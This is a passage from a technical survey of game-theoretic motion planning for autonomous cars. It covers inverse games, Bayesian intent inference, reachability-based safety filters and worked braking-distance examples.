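Geiger and Straehle (2020), in *Learning game-theoretic models of multiagent trajectories using implicit layers*, used the same idea to place a game solver inside a neural network. One part of the network estimates drivers' preferences from their past motion, and the solver uses them to predict trajectories. To keep this tractable, they used potential games and divided the joint plans into regions that each contain one equilibrium, such as "the red car goes first" and "the yellow car goes first". If the best plan in a region lies on its edge, the gradient is often zero, so training cannot use it to adjust the network. They tested the network on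 two sets of recorded highway merges.

### Considerate or just nervous

A driver who moves over by half a metre may be twice as worried about closeness as car 1, or may care about car 1. Social psychologists measure the second trait with an angle called social value orientation. A driver with angle $\varphi$ minimises

$$\cos\varphi \, J_{\text{own}} + \sin\varphi \, J_{\text{other}}$$

When $\varphi$ is 0 degrees, a driver considers only its own cost; at 45 degrees it weighs both drivers' costs equally, and at 90 degrees it considers only the other's. If car 2's own weight on the shortfall is 1, its combined cost is $\cos\varphi\, b^2 + (\cos\varphi + \sin\varphi)s^2$ plus a term it cannot affect, so it acts as if $w = 1 + \tan\varphi$. A weight of 2 corresponds to 45 degrees, so this manoeuvre cannot distinguish the considerate driver from the nervous one. They would behave differently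 where car 2 could reduce car 1's effort without changing the spacing.

In 2019 Wilko Schwarting and colleagues at MIT added this social value orientation angle to a game-theoretic planner. The planner estimated another driver's angle from the driver's motion, then computed a Nash equilibrium with that angle in the cost functions. They simulated merges and left turns across traffic, and tested the predictions on recorded traffic from NGSIM. Including social value orientation reduced the errors in predicted trajectories by 25%. The result is good evidence that a planner should allow for differences between drivers, but weaker evidence that the angle measures altruism.

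### A best guess or a range of possibilities

Maximum likelihood estimation returns one value even when many fit the observations equally well. *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (Jain, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulates an intersection where an oncoming car either goes straight or turns left across the planner's path. The planner must estimate the position the car is heading for, but both goals produce almost the same motion until the car enters the intersection, so the estimate is close to arbitrary. In one run, the planner estimated that the car would go straight and drove on. When the car turned instead, it was too late to avoid a collision.

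Bayesian inference combines the observed motion with a prior, which is what the car believed beforehand:

$$p(\theta \mid y) \propto p(y \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)$$

If half the cars turn left here and the motion so far fits both goals equally well, the probability of each goal given that motion, called the posterior, is still one half. Maximum likelihood amounts to assuming that every goal is equally common and keeping only the most probable one.

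Computing a posterior online usually means solving a game for each of many hypotheses at every time step. Some filters need fewer hypotheses, but they represent only one cluster of likely values, so they can't express that a driver might either turn left or go straight. Jain and colleagues solve the games in advance, while training a type of neural network called a variational autoencoder. Its encoder turns the last 15 observations into a probability distribution over 16 numbers. Its decoder converts a sample from that distribution into a goal, and a game solver computes the equilibrium for that goal. Training uses the slopes described above to adjust the encoder and decoder until the equilibria reproduce the observed motion, without needing labels for the true goals. On the road, the car skips the solver and draws 1,000 possible goals in about 7 milliseconds.

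The table gives collision rates for the simulated crossings in which the other car turned left. A crossing counts as a collision if the two cars came closer to each other than in any run where the planner knew the other car's true goal.

| How the planner treats the other car's goal | Other car reaches the intersection first | Planner reaches it first |
|---|---|---|
| Full posterior | 0.0% | 0.9% |
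| Most probable goal from the posterior | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| Maximum likelihood, random start | 17.1% | 7.6% |
| Maximum likelihood, start drawn from the learned prior | 16.3% | 6.0% |
| No inference, goal drawn from the learned prior | 17.8% | 7.6% |

When the other car arrived first, maximum likelihood was barely better than drawing a goal at random from the prior. Most of the improvement came from combining the prior with the observations, since even a single goal drawn from the posterior reduced collisions to under 1%. However, the test conditions favored the method, because the other car solved the same game as the planner and its goals came from the same distribution as the training data. A prior learned at one intersection could be badly wrong at another.

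Some preferences do not show in a car's motion. Jain and colleagues also simulated a car stuck behind a slower one on a single-lane road and tried to estimate the following driver's preferred speed. The posterior stayed wide, with two peaks close to those of the prior. When the car in front was faster, the posterior narrowed around the correct speed.

Cameras can help before there is any motion to analyse. In another simulation, blue cars always turned left and red cars always went straight, as a stand-in for turn signals. A planner that used a camera image as well as motion identified the other car's goal as soon as the car appeared. When the other car turned left ahead of it, this planner had no collisions and steered less than the planner that used motion alone, which had a 1.6% collision rate. Colour always matched the goal in this test, but real drivers sometimes forget to signal or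 change their minds.

### Driving before the intent is clear

A car that is unsure of another's goal can use a branching plan like the one in the previous section, also known as a contingency plan. If $p_k$ is the probability of hypothesis $k$, the planner solves

$$\min_{u_0,\, u_1,\, u_2,\dots} \; \sum_k p_k\, J_1(u_0, u_k; \theta_k)$$

where $u_0$ is the shared stretch and $u_k$ is the branch the car will follow if hypothesis $k$ turns out to be true.

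Suppose, with invented numbers, that the planning car is driving at 10 metres per second, is 25 metres from the point where an oncoming car would cross its path if it turned, and will know the other driver's intent in one second. If the planning car assumes the other will go straight and accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, after one second it is 14 metres from the crossing point at 12 metres per second. Stopping in time then requires very hard braking, at 5.1 metres per second squared. If it instead slows gently, at 1 metre per second squared, it can still stop by braking at 2.6, and it loses little time if the other car goes straight. How hard it should slow again depends on when the intent becomes clear. If that takes two seconds, gentle slowing leaves 7 metres and requires braking at 4.6, so the car should slow harder from the start. The car that accelerated would be 1 metre away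 at 14 metres per second and could not stop in time.

Jain and colleagues' safest planner hedges by grouping the 1,000 sampled goals into two clusters and minimising the average cost over both. When its car arrived first and the other car turned left, hedging was safer and more efficient than committing to the most probable goal, which sometimes led both cars to enter the intersection at the same time and then have to brake. When the other car went straight, hedging made a few runs slightly too cautious. Because the planner minimises an average, a dangerous but improbable goal may have little influence on the plan. Planning for the worst case avoids this but has a drawback, which the next section discusses.

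### When drivers misjudge each other

Inverse game methods usually assume that the drivers know one another's costs and that only the observer does not. In the toy game, suppose both drivers have a weight of 1. Car 1 knows this and gives way by a third of a metre. Car 2 wrongly believes that car 1 does not care about spacing and will not move, so it gives way by half a metre. A sixth of a metre remains. An observer who assumes that both drivers know each other's costs divides the distance each car gave way by this remainder and infers weights of 2 and 3, which reproduce the encounter exactly even though both true weights are 1.

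The mistake affects the next encounter. A car with a weight of 1 that expects car 2 to have a weight of 3 gives way by only 0.2 metres and plans for a shortfall of 0.2 metres. If car 2 correctly predicts the first car's move, it gives way by 0.4 metres, and the shortfall is twice what the first car planned for.

Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives*, also estimate what each driver believes about the others' objectives. In their model, driver $i$ has its own parameters $\theta^{i,i}$ and a guess $\theta^{i,j}$ of each other driver's parameters. Each driver solves the game it believes it is in and follows its own part of the solution. The observer searches for the parameters and guesses that best explain everyone's motion. For linear-quadratic games, Khan and colleagues prove that the usual method's error has a lower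 bound that depends on how far the drivers' beliefs diverge.

Khan and colleagues simulated pairs of cars whose drivers both wanted to move to the same lane, each with a wrong idea of the other's target. Some pairs got stuck, with each car holding back for the other. An observer who assumed that the drivers knew each other's targets might conclude that both wanted to stay where they were. Once one driver began to change lanes, Khan and colleagues' method recovered both drivers' targets and that driver's mistaken belief.

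The extra unknowns make the answer more ambiguous. In the toy game the observer must infer four numbers from two measured movements, so many explanations fit. Even in linear-quadratic games the search can stop at a solution that is only locally best. In the lane change the method first found a wrong explanation, in which each driver thought the other was aiming for the middle of the road. It never fully recovered the second driver's belief, because that belief no longer affected either driver's actions once the cars had separated. The simulated drivers behaved exactly as the model assumed, so the experiment does not show how often real drivers misjudge each other in this way.

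### Fitting a game to recorded drivers

Khakpour and colleagues made the most direct comparison with human driving by fitting their differential game to 819 vehicles recorded at four intersections in Washington, D.C. For each vehicle they estimated ten parameters, including its preferred speed, its weights on steering, braking and keeping a gap, and a perception delay. A search procedure solved the game with different values and kept those that best reproduced the vehicle's path and timing. The fitted game matched the vehicles' positions to within 1.00 metre on average, compared with 1.46 metres for SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator with rule-based drivers, after the same fitting.

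A good fit is weak evidence that drivers anticipate one another. Khakpour and colleagues also fitted a version in which each car treats the others' motion as fixed, and one in which all the cars minimise their total cost. These fitted almost as well, with errors of 1.03 and 1.05 metres. The models' errors differed more on vehicles left out of the fitting. For these vehicles, each model was given only the starting state and route, and used average parameters for similar vehicles. The table shows the average position errors in metres. The fourth model learns drivers' costs from recordings and assumes that the other vehicles hold their speed.

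| Model | All vehicles | Vehicles with others nearby | Vehicles without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash game | 7.45 | 7.62 | 7.16 |
| Others' motion fixed | 7.78 | 8.09 | 7.23 |
| All cars minimise total cost | 7.77 | 8.04 | 7.31 |
| Learned driver costs | 8.38 | 8.55 | 8.10 |
| SUMO | 11.06 | 10.68 | 11.72 |

The game's advantage over the fixed-motion version is largest, as expected, among vehicles that had others nearby, but even there it is only about 6%. The 7-metre errors come mostly from timing, partly because the recordings do not include the traffic lights. When the models were also given where each vehicle would end up, none predicted positions significantly better than the others.

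The recordings also did not determine the most important safety parameter, the weight on the game's penalty for a predicted conflict. Drivers at these intersections kept so far apart that the penalty rarely applied, and almost any weight fitted equally well. In 93 much tighter simulated conflicts, raising the weight from 100 to 1,000 reduced the share that ended in a collision from 43% to 12%, and a much stiffer barrier around each vehicle eliminated the remaining collisions. Khakpour and colleagues therefore recommend setting such weights from safety targets. That makes sense for a simulator, but a planner may need to predict whether a particular driver will brake in a near miss, which can't be learned from recordings of ordinary driving.

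Drivers also differ from one another in ways that an average doesn't capture. Khakpour and colleagues found that including a perception delay improved the fit, with a median fitted delay of 1.31 seconds. But using the average delay for new drivers made the predictions slightly worse. A car would have to estimate such traits while driving alongside the person.

### People who do not play equilibria

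Drivers do not solve differential games. They look away, react late and follow habits. Khakpour and colleagues accept this and use the equilibrium to compute how a conflict resolves, without claiming that drivers calculate it. On that view, a game should be judged by its predictions, and theirs offer modest support. Other researchers change the model of the driver instead.

One common change is to let people choose badly with some probability, as Fisac and colleagues did in their highway game. In this logit model, a driver picks action $u$ with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda U(u)}$, where $U$ is the action's payoff and $\lambda$ measures rationality. Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko (2026), in *Inverse Learning in 2 × 2 Games*, assume that each of two drivers responds in this way to the other's last action. The shares of "both go", "both yield" and the two mixed outcomes then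 settle to fixed values, and the researchers estimate the payoffs from those values.

The model doesn't require drivers to anticipate each other, but it can predict unrealistic traffic. With the costs from the merging table in the previous section and two equally rational drivers, it predicts that both go at once in at least 12% of moves, whatever the value of $\lambda$. The cause is the cycle of simultaneous replies described in that section.

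Aguirre Salazar and colleagues also fit a correlated equilibrium, in which drivers use a shared signal, like the traffic light in the earlier example, to avoid going at the same time. If one car always goes and the other always yields in the observations, every set of payoffs that makes those two outcomes equilibria fits equally well. Only mistakes and near misses would narrow the payoffs down. They tested both methods on synthetic games and on traffic simulated in SUMO, so the comparison concerns SUMO's yielding rules, not people's behaviour.

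Another approach keeps drivers close to their habits. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory Planning*, add a penalty for departing from a reference behaviour $\tilde\pi$, which makes a driver's choices follow

$$\pi(u) \propto \tilde\pi(u)\, e^{-Q(u)/\lambda}$$

where $Q$ is the cost of an action and what follows it. Here a larger $\lambda$ means more habit. If a driver habitually goes 20% of the time and going would lower the cost by 2, the driver goes 65% of the time when $\lambda = 1$ and 27% when $\lambda = 5$. Liu and colleagues increase $\lambda$ when others are close, on the idea that people rely more on familiar behaviour in risky moments. A neural network infers the cost weights from recent motion and a map.

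In 50 simulated five-vehicle merges, Liu and colleagues' method had no collisions, compared with one when $\lambda$ was fixed and two for an earlier method of the same type. These counts are too low to show that changing $\lambda$ prevented collisions. The average trajectory error fell from 13.2 to 11.0, but with only two agents all the methods did about equally well. The demonstrations came from simulation, which Liu and colleagues name as a limitation. They also ran the planner on two small robots crossing paths with a person, and it took 35 milliseconds per step. The reference behaviour is centred on the solver's own current plan, so the penalty may partly stabilize the solver instead of describing human habit.

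The mixed-strategy method of Sun and colleagues treats each observed path as one draw from a range of paths the person might have taken, so a detour need not be the best move under some cost function. The evidence for this method also comes from simulation.

Risk-aware models assume that people choose consistently but dislike bad outcomes more than an average would suggest. A standard version replaces the expected cost with

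$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\kappa J}\big]$$

where a larger $\kappa$ gives more influence to the worst outcomes. In the merging table, a driver who minimises expected cost goes if the other car's probability of going is below 4.9%. With $\kappa = 0.02$ the limit drops to 1.6%. This could explain why some drivers wait for gaps that others take. But a driver who puts a higher cost on crashes would behave in the same way, so a car watching only merges could not tell the two apart. To estimate $\kappa$ separately, researchers would need to observe the same driver facing different levels of risk, and the Washington recordings contain few tight conflicts.

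## Why an equilibrium does not guarantee safety, and what can

A car that estimates other drivers' costs well can compute an equilibrium close to what those drivers usually do. Its plan can still end in a crash, because any of those drivers can act differently.

### A collision-free plan that ends in a crash

Suppose an autonomous car follows a human-driven car in a single lane, both at 20 metres per second. In the game, each driver has a cost for braking and for leaving that speed, and the cars must stay at least 10 metres apart. If both hold their speed with a gap of exactly 10 metres, neither has any cost, so the plan is a Nash equilibrium. Then a dog, which was not a player in the game, runs into the road. The driver in front brakes at 8 metres per second squared. The autonomous car takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 6, the most it can manage. From then until the front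 car stops, the gap in metres after $t$ seconds is

$$10 - 4t^2 + 3(t - 0.5)^2$$

The gap reaches zero after 2.1 seconds, when the autonomous car is still moving 7.2 metres per second faster than the car it hits.

The stopping distances give the gap that it needed:

$$20 \times 0.5 + \frac{20^2}{2 \times 6} - \frac{20^2}{2 \times 8} = 10 + 33.3 - 25 = 18.3 \text{ metres}$$

This is a simplified version of the following-distance rule in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). The full rule also allows for the rear car accelerating during its response time. Accelerating at 2 metres per second squared for that half second would increase the required gap to 22 metres.

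Faster replanning helps, but it isn't enough. Even a car that responds instantly needs 8.3 metres, and every tenth of a second of delay adds 2 metres. With a 10-metre gap, the car has about 0.08 seconds to respond, so a planner that replans every quarter of a second is too slow.

The 10-metre plan would have been safe if the front car could brake no harder than 6 metres per second squared. The game did not include that limit, but the plan's safety depended on it because the driver in front never brakes in the equilibrium.

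### What the Nash condition leaves out

Each Nash inequality compares a player's cost with what the same player would pay after changing its own plan. Neither limits what player 1 pays when player 2 changes plan. The exception is a zero-sum game, where $J_2 = -J_1$. Substituting this into player 2's inequality gives

$$J_1(\gamma_1^*, \gamma_2) \le J_1(\gamma_1^*, \gamma_2^*) \quad \text{for every } \gamma_2$$

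Safety proofs use zero-sum games because, if player 1 follows its equilibrium strategy, it never incurs more than the equilibrium cost, whatever player 2 does.

An equilibrium plan from a general-sum game is safe only if the estimated costs are right and everyone follows the same equilibrium. In simulation, vehicles that followed different equilibria mostly collided. The solver must also converge to an acceptable solution, and it can converge to a bad one, as it did for five of the hallway plans. Finally, the model of the cars must be accurate. If rain halves both cars' braking, the required gap grows from 18.3 to 26.7 metres.

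### A game against the worst driver

To get the ceiling, engineers give up predicting the other driver and compute what the worst possible driver could do. Let $x$ be the joint state of two cars and $l(x)$ the distance between them minus the distance that counts as a collision. The autonomous car picks its control $u$ to keep the smallest future value of $l$ as large as possible. The other driver picks $d$, within assumed physical limits, to make it as small as possible. The value function $V(x,t)$ is the closest approach from state $x$ when both play this way until time $T$. It satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation:

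$$\min\Big\{\, l(x) - V,\;\; \frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \max_{u}\min_{d}\, \nabla_x V^{\top} f(x,u,d) \Big\} = 0, \qquad V(x,T) = l(x)$$

The first term keeps $V$ from exceeding the present distance, because the closest approach is measured over a period that includes the present. When the closest approach is still to come, the second term is zero, so $V$ stays constant while both sides play optimally.

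For the two cars in one lane, a formula solves the equation. Let $g$ be the gap, $v_r$ the rear car's speed and $v_f$ the front car's. With the same braking limits, no response delay, a horizon long enough for both cars to stop, and a rear car at least as fast as the front one,

$$V = g - \frac{v_r^2}{12} + \frac{v_f^2}{16}$$

If both cars brake as hard as they can, $V$ does not change. If the front car brakes while the rear car keeps its speed, $V$ falls by $v_r$ metres per second. At 20 metres per second, a half-second delay therefore reduces $V$ by 10 metres, which is the first term in the stopping-distance sum.

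Reachability analysis computes the backward reachable tube, the set of states where $V \le 0$. Weekly and Bayen (2026) explain in *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* that the other vehicle can force a collision within the horizon from any state inside the tube, whatever the car does, while the car can always avoid one from any state outside it. On the boundary, the car must use an avoiding control immediately.

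Most states have no such formula, so a computer solves the equation on a grid, usually offline because the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Using the position and heading of one car relative to the other cuts the two-car state from eight variables to five. *DualShield* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) solved this five-variable game on a grid of 41 million points, which took about three hours on a workstation. The car then only has to look up values while driving.

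A table computed in advance goes out of date when conditions change, as the rain example shows. Weekly and Bayen's solver, which runs on a graphics processor, can recompute small tubes while the robot moves. It solved a three-variable pursuit game in 9 milliseconds and a four-variable game, with about a million grid points, in 16 milliseconds. A fifth variable with 31 grid values would multiply the work by at least 31, so a coarse tube for two cars would take half a second or more. That is fast enough to adjust for rain but too slow to run inside the control loop.

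### The safety filter

A safety filter uses the value function to supervise another planner. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard et al., 2025) describes the simplest kind, the last-resort filter. It leaves the planner's action unchanged while $V$ is positive and replaces it with the best avoidance action when $V$ reaches zero. The planner can be a game solver, a neural network or a person, because the safety proof does not depend on how the planner works.

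The override is abrupt. A gentler filter limits how fast $V$ may fall, by requiring

$$\frac{dV}{dt} \ge -\alpha V$$

even if the other driver does the worst thing at that moment. The filter then picks the action closest to the planner's that meets the condition. For the two cars in one lane, it caps the rear car's acceleration at $6(\alpha V / v_r - 1)$. With $\alpha$ at 1 per second and both cars at 20 metres per second, the rear car may keep its speed at a gap of 28.3 metres. At 18.3 metres it has to brake at 3 metres per second squared, although the front car has not touched its brakes. At 8.3 metres it has to brake fully, which is when a last-resort filter would first step in. A larger $\alpha$ lets the car come closer before the filter acts.

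Oh and colleagues tested a gentle filter of this type on 83 people in a racing simulator. Drivers reported more control, comfort and satisfaction than with a last-resort filter, and the gentle filter was at least as robust. However, its value function came from a neural network, so the exact proof no longer applies. *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions* (2020) reports a similar contrast in driving experiments where a human-driven car swerved into the path of a robot car as the two swapped lanes. A controller that changed the planner's action only as much as safety required still completed the lane swap, while one that switched to pure avoidance swerved more violently off the road.

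### Why the worst case is too much

Ordinary traffic often enters states from which a determined driver could force a crash. In *Negotiation-Aware Reachability-Based Safety Verification for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Scenarios*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2021) replayed 15 recorded roundabout encounters, all of which had ended safely. A tube that allowed the other driver every physically possible manoeuvre flagged all 15 as unsafe. In one, the filter stopped the autonomous car even though the other driver was yielding and stopped 6 metres away.

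With a third car there may be no safe state. Bahati, Gibson and Bayen (2021), in *Multi-Adversarial Safety Analysis for Autonomous Vehicles*, put an autonomous car between two human-driven ones in a single lane. It could accelerate or brake at up to 2 metres per second squared and the others only at up to 1.5, yet no state was guaranteed safe. If all three start at the same speed, and the front car brakes and the rear car accelerates at their limits, the space between those two shrinks by $1.5t^2$ metres in $t$ seconds, whatever the middle car does. With 60 metres of free space, there is a collision within 6.3 seconds.

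Bahati and colleagues recovered some safe states by modelling the rear driver with a standard car-following rule and assuming the worst case only for the driver's reaction time. They acknowledge that real drivers will not always follow this rule.

Most filters avoid solving the larger game by checking each neighbour separately. This keeps the computation small, but the pairwise checks can conflict. Avoiding the car behind may require the autonomous car to speed up just when avoiding the car in front requires it to brake, and neither two-car value function accounts for this conflict.

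### Hostile for a few seconds

The following methods all weaken the worst case. *Encoding Defensive Driving as a Dynamic Nash Game* (Chiu, Fridovich-Keil and Tomlin, 2020) limits how long the worst case lasts. In its game, the other road users try to get close to the autonomous car for the first $T_{\text{adv}}$ seconds, as a distracted driver might do by accident, and then switch to ordinary costs. The game is general-sum, so it can include several road users, and iLQGames can solve it.

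The effect of the time limit is easy to compute for the two cars in one lane. If the front car brakes fully for $\tau$ seconds, where $\tau$ is at least half a second, and then holds its speed, the rear car needs a gap of

$$4\tau + \tfrac{4}{3}\tau^2 \text{ metres}$$

Staying safe through one second of hostility requires a gap of 5.3 metres. The formula gives the full 18.3 metres at 2.5 seconds, when the front car has stopped. The 10-metre gap is enough for 1.6 seconds.

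Chiu and colleagues suggest choosing the longest hostile phase that barely changes the ordinary plan. In this example that would be 1.6 seconds, the longest phase for which the car can keep its 10-metre gap. The rule therefore provides only the protection available without widening the gap, which may be too little if the other driver brakes to a standstill. Replanning does not solve this, because a car that has left only enough room for a 1.6-second brake has already used that room if the braking continues.

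In one simulation, an autonomous car met an oncoming car on a two-lane road. With no hostile phase, the autonomous car hardly moved from its lane because its plan relied on the other car making room. With a five-second hostile phase, it swerved outwards. The swerve was small because it only had to delay any collision until after the hostile phase, when the other driver would cooperate again. The solver took less than half a second for this game and less than 0.75 seconds for an intersection with a second car and a pedestrian.

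Chiu and colleagues do not prove a safety result. They report only planned trajectories and do not test them against a badly behaved car, so there are no collision rates to compare. Their method can, however, adjust how trusting or defensive a plan is.

### Narrower limits on the other driver

Tian and colleagues kept the zero-sum game but restricted what the opponent can do. A learned predictor forecasts the other car's path and speed. A Stackelberg model represents that car's driver as either a leader, who expects others to give way, or a follower, who accommodates them. The planner updates the probability of each role from the driver's recent accelerations. It assigns probabilities to 200 possible acceleration profiles, each with a tube computed offline. It then combines the tubes of the most likely profiles until their total probability reaches 90%.

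A tube based on the predictor alone wrongly flagged nine of the 15 safe encounters as dangerous, while one that also used the driver's inferred role flagged four. Tian and colleagues conclude that the method can still detect danger, but their test could not show this because none of the encounters was dangerous. By the method's own estimate, the other driver may act outside the chosen profiles up to 10% of the time, and the reachability proof does not cover those cases.

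An opponent can also exploit the inference. Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, studied a filter that tracks the probability of each hypothesis about the other person and ignores any that falls below a threshold. For example, an autonomous car may not know whether someone crossing the road is a pedestrian, who moves at up to 2 metres per second, or a Segway rider, who may move at 8. Once the car is confident that the person is a pedestrian, the filter can stop guarding against the faster speed. In simulation, a learned adversary delayed this identification by moving in a way that kept the two probabilities nearly equal.

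Hu's contribution is a certificate for this filter that does not require perfect inference. The computer simulates many encounters from random safe-looking starts and counts the failures. If $N$ runs produce none, the failure probability is at most $\epsilon$ with confidence $1-\beta$, as long as

$$(1-\epsilon)^N \le \beta$$

If 688 runs produce no failures, they certify a failure rate of at most 1% with 99.9% confidence. Certifying a rate of one in a million at the same confidence would take about 6.9 million runs. Hu restricts the certificate to states where the inference is expected to be reliable, and this certified a considerably larger safe set than a standard test that ignores inference quality. The guarantee no longer covers every possible driver, only encounters like the simulated ones with the simulated opponent.

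In *Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games* (Christie and Losey, 2025), the designer sets the limit by hand instead. The robot commits to a sequence of actions and considers the worst reply from a person who has seen it, so its cost is the upper value of the zero-sum game. With no limit on the replies, the robot would be extremely cautious, because a committed plan cannot react. A car that commits to holding 20 metres per second for 5 seconds travels 100 metres. If the car in front brakes and stops after 25 metres, the plan needs a gap of 75 metres. The designer therefore allows only human actions within a distance $\lambda$ of a predicted sequence. The robot also replans at every step, so it can revise the sequence it committed to.

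The method, called MCLQ, starts from the solution of a linear-quadratic game. It then tries random changes to the person's actions, mostly keeping those that hurt the robot, and random changes to the robot's actions, mostly keeping those that help. Christie and Losey show that the search approaches the robust plan as the number of samples grows. But a real robot stops after a fixed number of samples, and if the search has missed the person's most harmful response, the plan will look safer than it is.

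In simulation, a larger $\lambda$ led to fewer collisions and longer routes. Collisions were generally rarest when the robot's model of the person was correct, so the margin did not fully make up for a wrong model. Christie and Losey also had 24 people build a Lego tower while a small drone circled the room, using either MCLQ or iLQGames. MCLQ came within half a metre of people significantly less often and completed at least as many circuits. This is good evidence that MCLQ behaves better around people who walk normally, but little evidence about cars, because the study had only one person and one slow drone at a time.

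### Reachable sets inside an equilibrium

Mai, Liwang and colleagues (2025) returned to a potential game in *Game-Theoretic Safe Multi-Agent Motion Planning with Reachability Analysis* and added a margin for disturbances. They compute an ellipsoid around each robot's planned path that contains every position a bounded disturbance, such as wind, could push the robot to. Each robot's cost rises steeply when its ellipsoid nears a neighbour's.

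Like Käfer and colleagues, Mai and colleagues use a falling potential to prove that the robots reach an approximate equilibrium, but their proof closes the gap in the earlier argument. A robot changes its plan only if doing so lowers its cost by at least $\epsilon$, so an inexact reply cannot raise the potential. The implementation considers only nearby robots, and Mai and colleagues expect that ignoring the others makes little difference.

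The theorem is about convergence and does not rule out collisions. The penalty for overlapping ellipsoids is finite, so a robot can accept some overlap if that reduces its other costs enough. Mai and colleagues observed this when they tuned the penalty's steepness. Some robots collided at values of 1 and 5, none collided at 10, and at 15 they took longer routes.

With the chosen value, simulated fleets of 3 to 15 drones had no collisions at any of four noise levels, in 50 runs of each combination of fleet size and noise level. A version that penalised plain distance instead reached its goals slightly faster but had collisions when the noise was high. In a hardware test, three small wheeled robots crossed an intersection and never came closer than 40 centimetres, where 30 centimetres counted as a collision. A fourth robot, placed too far away to interact, did not change the result.

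These tests resemble a warehouse more than a road, because all the robots run the same algorithm and exchange their states. The ellipsoids cover only random disturbances to a robot that is trying to follow its plan, so they don't account for a driver who changes plan, for example to brake for a dog.

### A guard on another planner

Yang and colleagues kept the assumption of a hostile opponent and used the value function in both the planner and a gentle safety filter. The planner, a diffusion model, starts from random control sequences and refines them over many rounds. In each round it samples 2,000 candidates and moves towards those with better scores. Entering the backward reachable tube worsens a candidate's score, which steers the planner towards safe routes early. The filter then checks the first action before the car executes it.

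In a quarter-scale simulation, an autonomous car had to make a U-turn across the path of two human-driven cars. Each of those two cars either yielded, ignored the autonomous car, or accelerated as hard as it could to get there first. All four planners in the table assumed the other cars would keep a constant speed, and each planner ran 100 trials.

| Planner | Completed the U-turn | Collided | Time to complete | Computing time per step |
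|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion with a distance penalty | 90% | 10% | 4.3 s | 0.41 s |
| Standard model predictive control | 0% | 0% | none completed | 0.38 s |
| Sampling planner with a last-resort filter | 80% | 0% | 7.4 s | 0.24 s |
| DualShield | 100% | 0% | 4.7 s | 0.78 s |

Standard model predictive control avoided every collision but never completed the turn, so a collision rate means little without a measure of progress. The sampling planner used the same value function as DualShield but was much slower. Part of DualShield's advantage probably comes from planning around unsafe states instead of waiting for the filter to intervene, though the planners also search differently.

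The proof guarantees less than one might infer from these results. The value function looks only one second ahead, and in the braking example the crash came after 2.1 seconds, so a one-second tube would have classified the 10-metre gap as safe. The filter also has a slack variable, which lets it violate the safety condition, at a very high penalty, when no action satisfies it. This lets the filter return an answer even when the car is squeezed between two others, but safety is no longer guaranteed.

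The limits assumed for the other drivers matter most. These drivers can accelerate as hard as the autonomous car but turn at only 10 degrees per second, compared with 60 for the autonomous car. At 2 metres per second, a car moves about 17 centimetres sideways in one second if it turns at 10 degrees per second, and about 95 centimetres if it turns at 60. The simulated drivers raced for position but did not swerve, so the test never went beyond the assumed turning limit. Even within that limit, 100 independent trials without a collision would rule out only collision rates above about 3%, at 95% confidence, and these trials were not fully independent because they repeated ten scenarios ten times each. DualShield also takes 0.78 seconds to compute a plan whose steps last 0.1 seconds.

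### When the limit is wrong

A reachability proof shows that no collision will occur if the other driver stays within specified limits. If the driver exceeds them, the proof no longer guarantees safety, though the outcome may still be better than without a filter. Suppose the autonomous car keeps the 18.3-metre gap required for a front car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared, but the front car brakes at 9. The autonomous car, already braking fully, hits it at 5.8 metres per second. If the front car instead runs into a stationary lorry and stops instantly, the autonomous car hits it at 17.3 metres per second. Preventing that collision would require a gap of 43.3 metres.

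Limits based on physics are therefore more robust than limits based on inferred intentions. A driver who seemed willing to yield can look down at a phone, but tyres cannot suddenly gain grip. When a filter narrows its limits because a driver looks cooperative, the car keeps less distance, and it cannot regain that distance in the half second after the impression proves wrong. Hu's restriction to states with reliable inference reduces this risk. A planner could also use the inferred limits to choose its route and the physical ones in its final filter, though the filter would then intervene more often.

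Mai and colleagues acknowledge that disturbances may exceed fixed bounds in practice, and propose estimating the bounds and recomputing the reachable sets during operation. Weekly and Bayen's solver makes this more feasible for small problems. Recomputing works well for slow changes such as rain or a heavy load, but when there is sudden braking, the true bound can be estimated only after the braking has begun.

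RSS addresses the problem with a weaker guarantee. According to *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020), it aims for a car never to cause an accident, though the car may still be in one. RSS defines a safe distance for each situation and the response required once a car has lost it. If a collision follows, whoever failed to respond properly is responsible. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification of the rules, describes how two cars driving towards each other in one lane share the duty to brake. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) says that if everyone follows the rules, the result is a "driving utopia" without collisions.

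This promise also depends on assumed limits, because the safe distance is calculated from the front car's maximum braking. It requires much less of the autonomous car than the zero-sum game does, since the car does not have to escape every attacker. A car hemmed in by two hostile drivers has no safe state in the game of Bahati and colleagues, but it can still keep its distance from the car in front and brake when the rules require it. An earlier account of the lane-swapping experiments, *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Probabilistic Planning Frameworks* (2018), acknowledges that absolute safety on a crowded road "may not be realistic".

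## Do game planners drive better than planners that predict first?

A safety filter works with any planner, so computing an equilibrium underneath it is justified only if the vehicle drives better as a result. The best evidence comes from closed-loop tests, in which the vehicle replans as the others move. The strength of that evidence depends largely on whether the other vehicles are controlled by copies of the same planner, scripts, replayed recordings or people.

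### A merge in which every car plays the game

Le Cleac'h and colleagues compared ALGAMES with an ordinary receding-horizon planner in the crowded ramp merge where constant-speed forecasts left 85% of merging cars waiting. They ran both planners from 100 starting positions, shifting each car by up to 2.5 metres along the road and 25 centimetres across it. Three cars were on the highway, and a merge counted as good if the ramp car was in second or third place after 6 seconds. With ALGAMES, this happened in 96% of the runs.

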